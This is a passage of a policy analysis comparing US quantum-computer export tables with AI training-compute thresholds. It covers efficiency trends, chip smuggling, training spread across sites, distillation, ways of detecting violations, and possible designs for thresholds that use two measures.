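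### Why a count of physical qubits may stop meaning much

The table is more vulnerable to a change in how much useful computation a physical qubit provides. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned logical qubits in the notes to the entry only to clarify that the table doesn't count them. The error limit also applies only to physical gates.

This made sense when the number of logical qubits followed roughly from the number of physical ones. The smallest useful surface-code patch takes 17 physical qubits, so a 98-qubit machine could hold five logical qubits. Quantinuum gets 48 from Helios, its 98-qubit machine, according to Constellation Research, because Helios can link any qubit directly to any other and so use denser codes. The 48 are too weakly protected from errors to break encryption, but two machines with the same number of physical qubits and the same C-NOT error could still differ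 almost tenfold in logical qubits, and the table would treat them alike.

A machine can also improve after its sale. If its owner installs a better error-correcting code, it can run longer calculations with the same number of physical qubits and the same C-NOT error. An exporter who had correctly found that the machine needed no licence would have no reason to revisit that finding.

Cat qubits also complicate a limit based on counting physical qubits. BIS defined a physical qubit as a two-level system whose operations "are not error corrected". A cat qubit is stored in a circuit with many levels, and its protection against flips is built into the hardware. Most engineers would probably count it as one physical qubit, though a seller might argue that it doesn't meet the definition. Either way, 2,000 cat qubits would be far more useful than 2,000 ordinary ones.

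The measure is becoming less reliable, but this matters only between 34 and 1,999 qubits, where the table is meant to separate better machines from worse ones.

### A training run that used to be rare

The AI thresholds have begun to cover ordinary products. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that developers announced about two such models a month in 2024 and that the total passed 30 by mid-2025. In January 2025, BIS published an export control on model weights with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. About a month later, in February, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model known to exceed it.

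Later counts are mostly guesswork, because the leading American companies no longer publish the figures needed. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. If they are right, by then the American threshold will cover more models than the European one did in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. It also estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that many H100s would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model would have taken six months.

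The cost of exceeding the AI limit falls more slowly. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. The table below starts from a cost of $140 million for 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, at $2 per H100-hour, and applies the 49% annual gain to earlier and later years.

| Year | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $460 million | $46 million |
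| 2026 | $140 million | $14 million |
| 2029 | $42 million | $4.2 million |
| 2032 | $13 million | $1.3 million |

These figures are rough because chip rents don't exactly follow chip prices and training with lower-precision numbers costs less. But they weaken the argument that compute thresholds automatically exempt small companies, because by 2029 a medium-sized start-up could afford a training run above the EU's threshold. California's law will be better at exempting small companies as training gets cheaper, because its heaviest duties also depend on revenue.

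The fivefold yearly growth in the largest runs will probably slow. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Developers can give one run a growing share of the world's chips, or use the chips for longer, but neither can continue indefinitely.

### The same ability for less computation

While the largest runs grow, the computation needed for any given ability shrinks. This is what researchers call rising algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, then after three years developers need only 1/27 as much computation:

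10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model that would have exceeded the American threshold in 2023 would then fall well below even the European one in 2026, with the same abilities and dangers.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the yearly rate. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in 2025.

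The newest direct measurement, from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), is lower. They took one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

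| Yearly gain | What took 10²⁶ FLOP takes, after three years | Time until it fits under 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 2.8-fold (Epoch AI) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |

The low figure probably understates improvement in the largest runs. Patel and Han's models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than the American threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If real improvements behave like this, no single yearly rate of improvement applies at every scale,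 and a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP goes out of date faster than one at 10²³.

Patel and Han found that data contributed more than three times as much of the gain as recipes did. This is more troubling for regulators than the total gain, because BIS's counting rules for model weights left out the computation used to collect and sort data. A developer could have used a lot of computation to filter text, needed a much smaller training run as a result, and reported only the computation for that run.

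#### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that suggest a much faster change. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of this loss and proposes that companies use it as a shared measure for safety standards.

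In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All the models were tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In nine months it dropped about as far as it would have in five years at the old rate.

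Converting the change in slope into a rate of efficiency gives a result that makes no sense. Suppose the old slope reflected threefold yearly growth in effective computation (more chips and better methods combined), and each tripling lowers the loss by the same amount. A slope 7.1 times as steep would then require effective computation to grow by a factor of 3^7.1, or about 2,400, each year. Nobody's computing budget or research grew that fast. The old slope must have been unusually flat, or the measure behaves differently on recent models.

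There is good reason to think it was flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the line is mostly catching up and should level off. This seems the more likely explanation, but the data can't rule out a lasting change because they come from one company and the steep part covers less than a year.

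Broader tests of ability don't show the same break. In a note of 5 December, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output. A model may predict text much better without benefiting much more from a long chain of reasoning.

Pretraining at one leading company barely improved for years and then improved very quickly. Whichever explanation is right, a timetable for revising a FLOP threshold would have been wrong in both periods if it had assumed an average rate of improvement.

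### Ability that a count of pretraining misses

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming, even though the company's loss data stayed flat. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that the progress came almost entirely after pretraining. Most of it came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before they reply.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. The scores appear to be on Epoch AI's index, where leading models gain about 14 points a year. If so, the 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress by the whole industry, or almost four years at the rate of 6 points a year seen before reasoning models appeared in September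 2024.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a programming test that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. This supports the view that reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration elsewhere, although several things changed in the same few months.

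A law can partly solve the problem by including reinforcement learning in its count, as California's does. In July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining, so a count of pretraining alone would have missed about half of the computation. But including the other half would only have doubled the total, which looks minor next to a threshold that covers runs of every size above 10²⁶ FLOP. An operation spent on reinforcement learning can also add much more ability than one spent on pretraining, and a total in FLOP gives them equal weight. Kaplan (2026) makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* about pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

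Training thresholds don't include the computation that a finished model uses to reason. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much. The extra reasoning may let the model produce a correct proof instead of a wrong one, without adding to its training compute.

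How dangerous a model is depends partly on how much computation its owner can pay for when running it. Two companies could run the same weights, one with a hundred times as much computation per question, and a regulator who looked only at the training run would see no difference between them.

### Which line ages faster

| What changes | Pace |
|---|---|
| Qubits needed for RSA-2048, 2019 to May 2025 | Halve every 17 months |
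| The same, 2019 to February 2026 | Halve every 11 months |
| Size of Quantinuum's largest machine, 2024 to 2025 | Doubles every 21 months |
| Computation for a given AI ability, at 1.9-fold a year | Halves every 13 months |
| The same, at 3-fold a year | Halves every 8 months |
| Computation in the largest training runs | Doubles every 5 months |
| Cost of a given amount of computation | Halves every 21 months |

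In both fields, better methods lower the scale at which a system becomes dangerous, and they do so at a similar pace. But the largest AI training runs have doubled in size about four times as often as Quantinuum's computers. The quantum rate is based on only two machines.

The quantum and AI limits differ even more in how far they sit from the danger they are meant to prevent. A quantum computer with 2,000 qubits would need to be fifty times larger to run the February 2026 design for code-breaking, so algorithms would have to improve a great deal before the table missed a computer that could break codes. The AI thresholds never had such a margin, because officials set them near the largest models of the time, where they expected the danger to begin. Any gain in efficiency therefore lets some model that would have been covered fall below the threshold. Developers can also use a new training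 method immediately on chips they already own, whereas a better factoring algorithm can't be used until someone builds a quantum computer able to run it.

BIS could leave the top of the quantum table alone for years and raise the lower steps when good 100-qubit machines become common. An AI regulator first has to decide what the threshold is for. If it should cover only the largest training runs, as the American one did at first, it has to rise about fivefold a year, from 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.25 × 10²⁸ after three years. A threshold meant to cover every model with the abilities that once took 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall about threefold a year. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three thousand times lower than under the first policy.

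## How the limits are evaded

People can evade a limit by breaking it or by complying in a way regulators didn't expect. Nvidia complied with the chip limits when it designed the H20 to fall just below them, so only a new rule could stop the sales. A trader who ships H100s to China under a false label breaks the law, so regulators can respond by enforcing the existing rules. US export law forbids any action taken "with intent to evade" its rules, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. In theory, that ban might cover products designed to fall just below a limit. But when Nvidia slowed the links on the A800 and H800, BIS changed the threshold and did not prosecute.

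### Avoidance under the quantum rule

The simplest way to avoid the quantum rule is to sell a machine just below a threshold in its table, which nothing in ECCN 4A906 prevents. A machine with 199 qubits instead of 200 has only 0.5% fewer, and the buyer can learn almost exactly as much from it.

It is harder to say whether qubits switched off in software count toward the limit. BIS appears to count the qubits that the hardware can use, so all 105 qubits on a 105-qubit chip would count even if the seller's software hides eight of them. But the note on connected qubits refers to "available" working qubits, and a seller could argue that a locked qubit isn't available. Counting locked qubits makes more sense if the buyer could remove the lock, and excluding them makes more sense if only the manufacturer can, which is how BIS treats ordinary computers with locked capacity. A seller who ships a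 locked machine and plans to send the unlocking code later has probably moved from avoidance to evasion, because the plan is evidence of intent to evade.

The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt more directly with linked machines. The entry controls qubit chips and circuits "specially designed" for a controlled computer, and a note says these include "coherent interconnects", the links that carry quantum states from one chip or trap to another. Suppose a buyer imports two 60-qubit computers with an average error of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Neither needs a licence, because a computer of that size is controlled only if its error is 10⁻⁴ or less. Joined, they would make a 120-qubit machine, which is controlled if its error is 10⁻³ or less, so a link designed to join them needs a licence.

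The averaging leaves a gap, however. If each computer is a 6-by-10 grid, it has 104 neighbouring pairs, and the link might add six more where the two edges meet. If those six have an error of 1%, the average over all 214 pairs is 7.7 × 10⁻⁴, and the combined machine needs a licence. At 2%, the average is 1.05 × 10⁻³, and neither the machine nor its link needs one, unless BIS leaves the linking gates out of the average. The entry is unclear on whether qubits on two different chips count as "nearest neighbours".

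Linking small quantum computers currently produces a poor large one, because the links have error rates much higher than 2%. In 2025 a University of Oxford team performed a two-qubit gate between two ion traps about two metres apart with 86% fidelity, an error rate of 14%.

The rule also covers much of what a buyer would need to assemble a quantum computer in their own country. It sets separate limits on refrigerators, amplifiers and cryogenic chips, and the entry for quantum computers includes devices designed to calibrate, start up, manipulate or measure the qubits of a controlled computer. It does not restrict general-purpose equipment, such as lasers, standard control electronics and refrigerators rated just below the limit, as long as the buyer and the purpose are lawful.

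A manufacturer could also overstate its machine's error rate. Inventing the figure would be illegal, because making a false statement to BIS is an offence. Using whichever of the two conventions for gate error gives the higher figure is probably lawful, because the entry prescribes neither. An outsider who saw only that figure could not tell which the company had done.

In the best-known official action against quantum buyers, BIS put 22 Chinese organisations on its Entity List in May 2024 for their part in China's quantum programme, including efforts to acquire American goods. The list restricts what suppliers may sell to named buyers. These listings are evidence of demand, but they give little information about how buyers have responded to the rule that introduced the table four months later.

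### Smuggled AI chips

The evidence of outright breach is much stronger for AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang said Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled to China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 H100s had been in one cluster, running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, they could have completed 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. The smuggled chips were probably scattered among many buyers, which would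 make them more useful for running models than for one very large training run.

Prosecutions provide a few firmer figures. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a Texas ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Prosecutors valued the ring's exports and attempted exports at at least $160 million. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty.

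In 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth $2.5 billion, according to AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026). At an assumed $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 67,000 chips, almost half the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If the charges are true, either that estimate is too low or a few large channels account for most of the smuggling.

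Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips that US investigators suspect it passed on to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive and returned to the post in late November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November 2026 rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule as a measure against circumvention through data centres in third countries and did not mention the case.

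The Associated Press reports a criminal investigation by the Commerce and Justice Departments. But Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December, and notes that the Justice Department had not confirmed an investigation. Singapore is examining whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its purchases, and whether servers shipped to Malaysia went on to another country. Singapore's prime minister said the chips never entered Singapore.

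Whether this was a breach of the controls or avoidance depends on where the chips ended up. If controlled chips went on from Malaysia to China without a licence, someone broke the law. If they stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them, BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 suggested that this was allowed, although BIS now disputes how far operators could rely on them. The November rule is meant to cover both cases by restricting such rentals and requiring licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries.

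Smuggling is also no longer the main way for Chinese companies to get good American chips, because the US government now allows large sales of them. According to the Associated Press, US chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including Nvidia's H200. That is more than six times the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. The most advanced chips remain off limits, so a black market for those will continue.

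### Training across distant sites

A developer who can't gather enough chips in one place can spread a training run across several sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips calculates corrections to the weights from its own share of the data, and all the groups average their corrections before the next step. For a model with 70 billion weights, one set of corrections at 16 bits is 140 gigabytes. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection takes almost 19 minutes, while calculating them may take ten seconds.

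In 2023, Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites average their changes. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold. In the example above, the sites would compute for 83 minutes and then exchange data for 19 minutes, and compression would shorten the exchange further.

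Training a model across separate sites can waste computation in two ways. Chips may sit idle while data moves between sites, and the copies of the model at different sites drift apart as they train, so each operation can contribute less to the final model. When Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights in 2024, its chips spent 83% of the time computing when the sites were on three continents and 96% when all were in the United States. Google researchers later found that the loss from drift shrinks as models grow.

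As of March 2026, the largest training run over ordinary internet connections with published figures was Covenant-72B, carried out by volunteers and companies who could join or leave during the run. The model has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the EU threshold and 1/200 of the American one. Its developers reported that the chips were computing about 94% of the time, so little time was lost to waiting. Large companies have done far bigger runs across several of their own data centres using fast private networks, as Google did for Gemini Ultra in 2023.

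Splitting a training run across data centres can evade a limit on capacity, but not a limit on total computation, because the operations count wherever they happen. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days needs 43 times the capacity at the November threshold, so a Chinese company could in principle rent that capacity from 43 data centres, each at the threshold.

Whether that would be lawful depends on whether the sites count as linked. Sites that exchange weights once an hour arguably work as one. But if 43 unrelated companies own them, each may be unaware of the others, and the rule requires a licence only from someone with knowledge. Biden's executive order had a similar gap. As Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order required reports only on clusters with internal links faster than 100 gigabits a second, far more than this kind of training needs between sites.

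Coordinating 43 landlords for a run two hundred times the size of Covenant-72B would still be very hard, and a developer able to do it might find smuggling easier. A more realistic worry is a run of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes a handful of sites.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers. Good answers, especially those with the reasoning written out, are much better training material than ordinary web text, so training the student takes far less computation than having it find the same methods by trial and error.

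In January 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same starting model, which had 32 billion weights. After training on examples written mostly by R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, it solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition on which R1 solved 80%. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the starting model, the resulting model solved 47%.

s1, a project led by Stanford researchers, used even less compute. The team took another version of that 32-billion-weight model and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than the American threshold. The model's score in the same competition rose from 8 to 17 problems out of 30, partly because the team also made it reason for longer. So little training can't have taught the model much mathematics.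 It drew out what the model had already learned in a far larger run, so this kind of distillation works only for someone who already has a good base model.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. That September, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected could have included text from OpenAI's models. Both statements could be partly true, since the web now contains a lot of such text.

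Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The evidence is in Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't examine, and the company used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. DeepSeek's share looks small for a large developer, but the s1 result is a reason not to dismiss a data set just because it is small.

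Even the larger numbers of exchanges would add little to a count of training compute. If each of Moonshot's alleged exchanges held 2,000 tokens, training a model with 32 billion active weights on all of them would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, almost five thousand times as much.

Opening false accounts breaks the teacher company's terms and may be fraud, but it doesn't put the student's developer over a threshold on training compute. BIS's repealed rule on model weights would have added the teacher's computation to the student's total in some cases. That works when one company owns both models, but a developer who queries a rival's model over the internet usually can't find out how much computation went into it.

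Distillation requires a teacher model that someone has already trained. It therefore weakens a limit that applies only to some developers, because those developers can distill models from developers the limit doesn't cover. If a cap applied to every developer, the only stronger teachers would be models that predate the cap.

### What could detect it

Ansari's table sorts twenty technical ways to monitor, verify and enforce limits on AI computing by how close they are to use. It includes the main ways to detect violations, including two that companies already run themselves.

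| Means of detection | Most useful against | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier records and site visits | Smuggled chips | In use |
| Location checks by signal delay | Smuggled chips | In use for some chips |
| Cloud billing records | Large runs on rented chips | In use for billing, separately at each provider |
| Automatic classification of workloads | Undeclared training | Works when customers cooperate |
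| Power and heat | Undeclared data centres | Usable for rough detection |
| Metering on the chip | Runs above a set total | Proposal |
| Logs of questions put to a model | Distillation | In use by some developers |

Supplier records identify a chip's first buyer but become less useful for tracing it with each resale. Inspections help, but prosecutors in the California case allege that the smugglers set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find. Checks on the chips themselves are harder to fool this way. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

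EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from how long they take to respond. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal makes the round trip between a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. This method works only if nobody can copy the chip's identity to another machine. It also can't locate a disconnected chip or show who is renting a connected one.

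BIS now asks about renters for some sales. Its January 2026 rule on chips for China requires exporters to list the intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip type and network traffic for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still divide the work among providers so that each one sees an unremarkable total. Cloud billing records would also miss any training on machines the developer owns.

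Software can also detect training from patterns in power use, memory traffic and communication. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false when undeclared training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of both those runs and the other jobs, it finds 95 of the runs and raises 495 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and it does worse when training is spread over several providers.

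The largest training runs draw too much power to hide easily. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s, which draw 45 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. An electricity company would notice that, and a satellite with an infrared camera might detect it. The 758 H100s at the November threshold draw only about one megawatt, as many ordinary buildings do. An observer also can't tell training from weather simulation by power use, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

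A meter on the chip would come closest to measuring the computation that a training limit restricts. In one design, thousands of small security blocks hold an allowance that falls with each authorised calculation, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Another design seals the AI chip in a case with a separate guard processor, which handles everything going in or out. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers designed those to find faults, and a hostile owner could tamper with them.

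No working prototype of such a meter existed when Ansari wrote in April 2026. Ansari quotes an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the meter, so a project started in 2026 would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, Ansari points out, the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to verify developers' own figures.

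None of the hardware methods would detect distillation, because the student model's training looks like any other small run. The private company that owns the teacher model has the best chance of detecting it, by looking for many accounts sending similar queries in a coordinated way, but it has no duty to check whether a rival has complied with a compute threshold.

### Why a quantum computer is harder to hide

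Few companies build quantum computers near the US limits, and each machine is large, expensive and delicate. It needs constant recalibration and usually needs visits from its maker's engineers, who would notice if it had moved to another country. A smuggler would also need to keep it serviced. The limits are easier to evade by reselling parts, such as refrigerators or amplifiers, or by using a computer remotely, which doesn't require moving it.

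AI chips number in the millions, and a buyer who loses one shipment to customs can order another. Any competent data centre can run the chips for years without help from Nvidia. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they have nothing to inspect when a company trains a model on chips that are already in place. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so the model can leave the country on a pocket-sized drive or over the internet.

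## Designs that could keep a training-compute limit accurate

Even perfect monitoring would not fix a limit that covers the wrong models. The training thresholds now in law count every operation alike, so a developer who gets ten times as much ability from each operation faces the same threshold as everyone else. The quantum rule handles a similar problem by adjusting its threshold with a second measure, and this is the feature most worth copying for AI. Its error limit rises with the number of qubits.

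The second measure for AI could be training efficiency, scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or the developer's spending. No known law or bill combines compute with efficiency in steps, so the table below uses an invented rule to show how one would behave.

### A table in the form of 4A906

Suppose a regulator publishes a reference recipe from 2023, consisting of a model design, a training method and a collection of text. A developer's efficiency is the computation needed to reach a given ability with the reference recipe, divided by the computation needed to reach it with the developer's recipe. A developer with an efficiency of 10 gets the same result with a tenth of the FLOP.

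| Row | Training compute (FLOP) | Falls under the rule if efficiency is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ to below 5 × 10²⁴ | 40 |
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁴ to below 10²⁵ | 20 |
| 3 | 10²⁵ to below 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ to below 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| 5 | 5 × 10²⁵ to below 10²⁶ | 2 |
| 6 | 10²⁶ or more | Any efficiency |

In each of the first five rows, the lowest compute multiplied by the required efficiency is 10²⁶. The last row, like the line for 2,000 qubits, has no second condition. The rule does not apply to runs below 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

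Oak and Reed are two invented models. Oak has 300 billion weights, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens with old methods. Reed has 40 billion weights and trains on the same number of tokens, but with methods three years newer than the reference. If efficiency triples every year, Reed's methods are 3³, or 27, times as efficient as the reference.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency | Efficiency needed to fall under the rule | Result | Compute × efficiency |
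|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 | 2 | Exempt | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Reed | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 27 | 20 | Covered | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover Oak but not Reed, even though Reed is the more capable model. The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover neither. The two-measure table would cover only Reed, although its developer used less than a seventh as much computation as Oak's.

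The steps cause trouble here, as they do for qubits. A run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with an efficiency of 9.9 is exempt, even though the product of the two figures is about 2.4 × 10²⁶. A regulator could drop the steps and apply the rule whenever the product reaches 10²⁶. The advantage of keeping them is that a developer far from any boundary needs only a rough idea of its efficiency.

### Where the table fails

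It may not be possible to estimate efficiency even roughly. Published estimates of the yearly gain include 1.9-fold and threefold. Over three years, the lower rate gives Reed an efficiency of 6.9 instead of 27, so the rule no longer covers Reed. That is a fourfold difference, compared with only 25% between the two conventions for gate error.

The regulator would also need the efficiency figure before the run starts. A developer could compare its recipe with the reference in small runs, but many improvements do little at small scale and much more at large scale, so these runs would understate the recipe's efficiency. Measuring efficiency at full scale means doing the run that the rule is supposed to limit.

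Estimates of training efficiency also depend on which ability is compared. DeepSeek doubled its V3 model's score in a mathematics competition with about 5% more chip-hours, so the extra training was very efficient when measured by mathematics. The same training would barely change a measure based on how well a model predicts text.

Companies advertise their quantum computers' error rates, which gives some protection against false reports to the regulator. But the leading American AI companies keep their training methods secret, so they could understate their efficiency without contradicting anything they have published. The regulator could instead assign one efficiency figure to the whole industry each year. That would be workable, but the second measure would then not help distinguish Oak from Reed.

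#### Test scores and spending

Test scores measure the abilities a regulator worries about more directly than training compute does, but they aren't available before training starts. Testing during training would partly solve this. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could pause to test the model at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and after every further doubling, which makes six tests, the last with 36% of the computation still to come. This would catch abilities that grow steadily during pretraining. It would work less well for abilities that appear in reinforcement learning, which usually comes afterwards, so the regulator would have to require more tests during that stage.

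Spending is known in advance, at least as a budget, and accountants already check it. But while a low error rate in the quantum table brings smaller machines under control, existing proposals use revenue and spending tests to exempt some developers whose models are already above the compute threshold. These tests therefore don't cover a small, efficient and dangerous model.

### How long it takes to change a number

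If no second measure works well enough, officials have to keep changing the compute limit. The table shows how long several procedures have taken. Its last column shows how much the computation needed for a fixed ability would fall over the same period if efficiency tripled every year.

| Procedure | Example | Time | Fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS interim final rule | From the first AI chip limits to their replacement, October 2022 to October 2023 | 12 months | 3-fold |
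| Wassenaar consensus | From agreement on a higher supercomputer limit to US adoption, December 2021 to March 2023 | 15 months | 4-fold |
| State review | From California's SB 53 to the first recommendations due under it, September 2025 to January 2027 | 15 months | 4-fold |
| Allied coordination | From Spain's quantum limits to the EU-wide list, May 2023 to November 2025 | 30 months | 16-fold |
| EU delegated act | From political agreement on 10²⁵ FLOP, December 2023, with no change by December 2026 | 36 months so far | 27-fold |

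The periods don't measure quite the same thing. The Wassenaar figure, for instance, leaves out the negotiations before the agreement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move fastest because it can issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. The quantum rule applied from the day of publication, although BIS gave exporters to Country Group A:1 another 60 days to comply. The drawback is that a policy officials can introduce so quickly is also easy to reverse, as they showed with Nvidia's H20 chip.

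A limit on training inside the United States probably couldn't use this shortcut, because the shortcut depends on a 2018 law about export controls. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would require the ordinary rulemaking procedure for all its regulations. Under that procedure, an agency must usually publish a proposal and consider comments before it adopts a rule.

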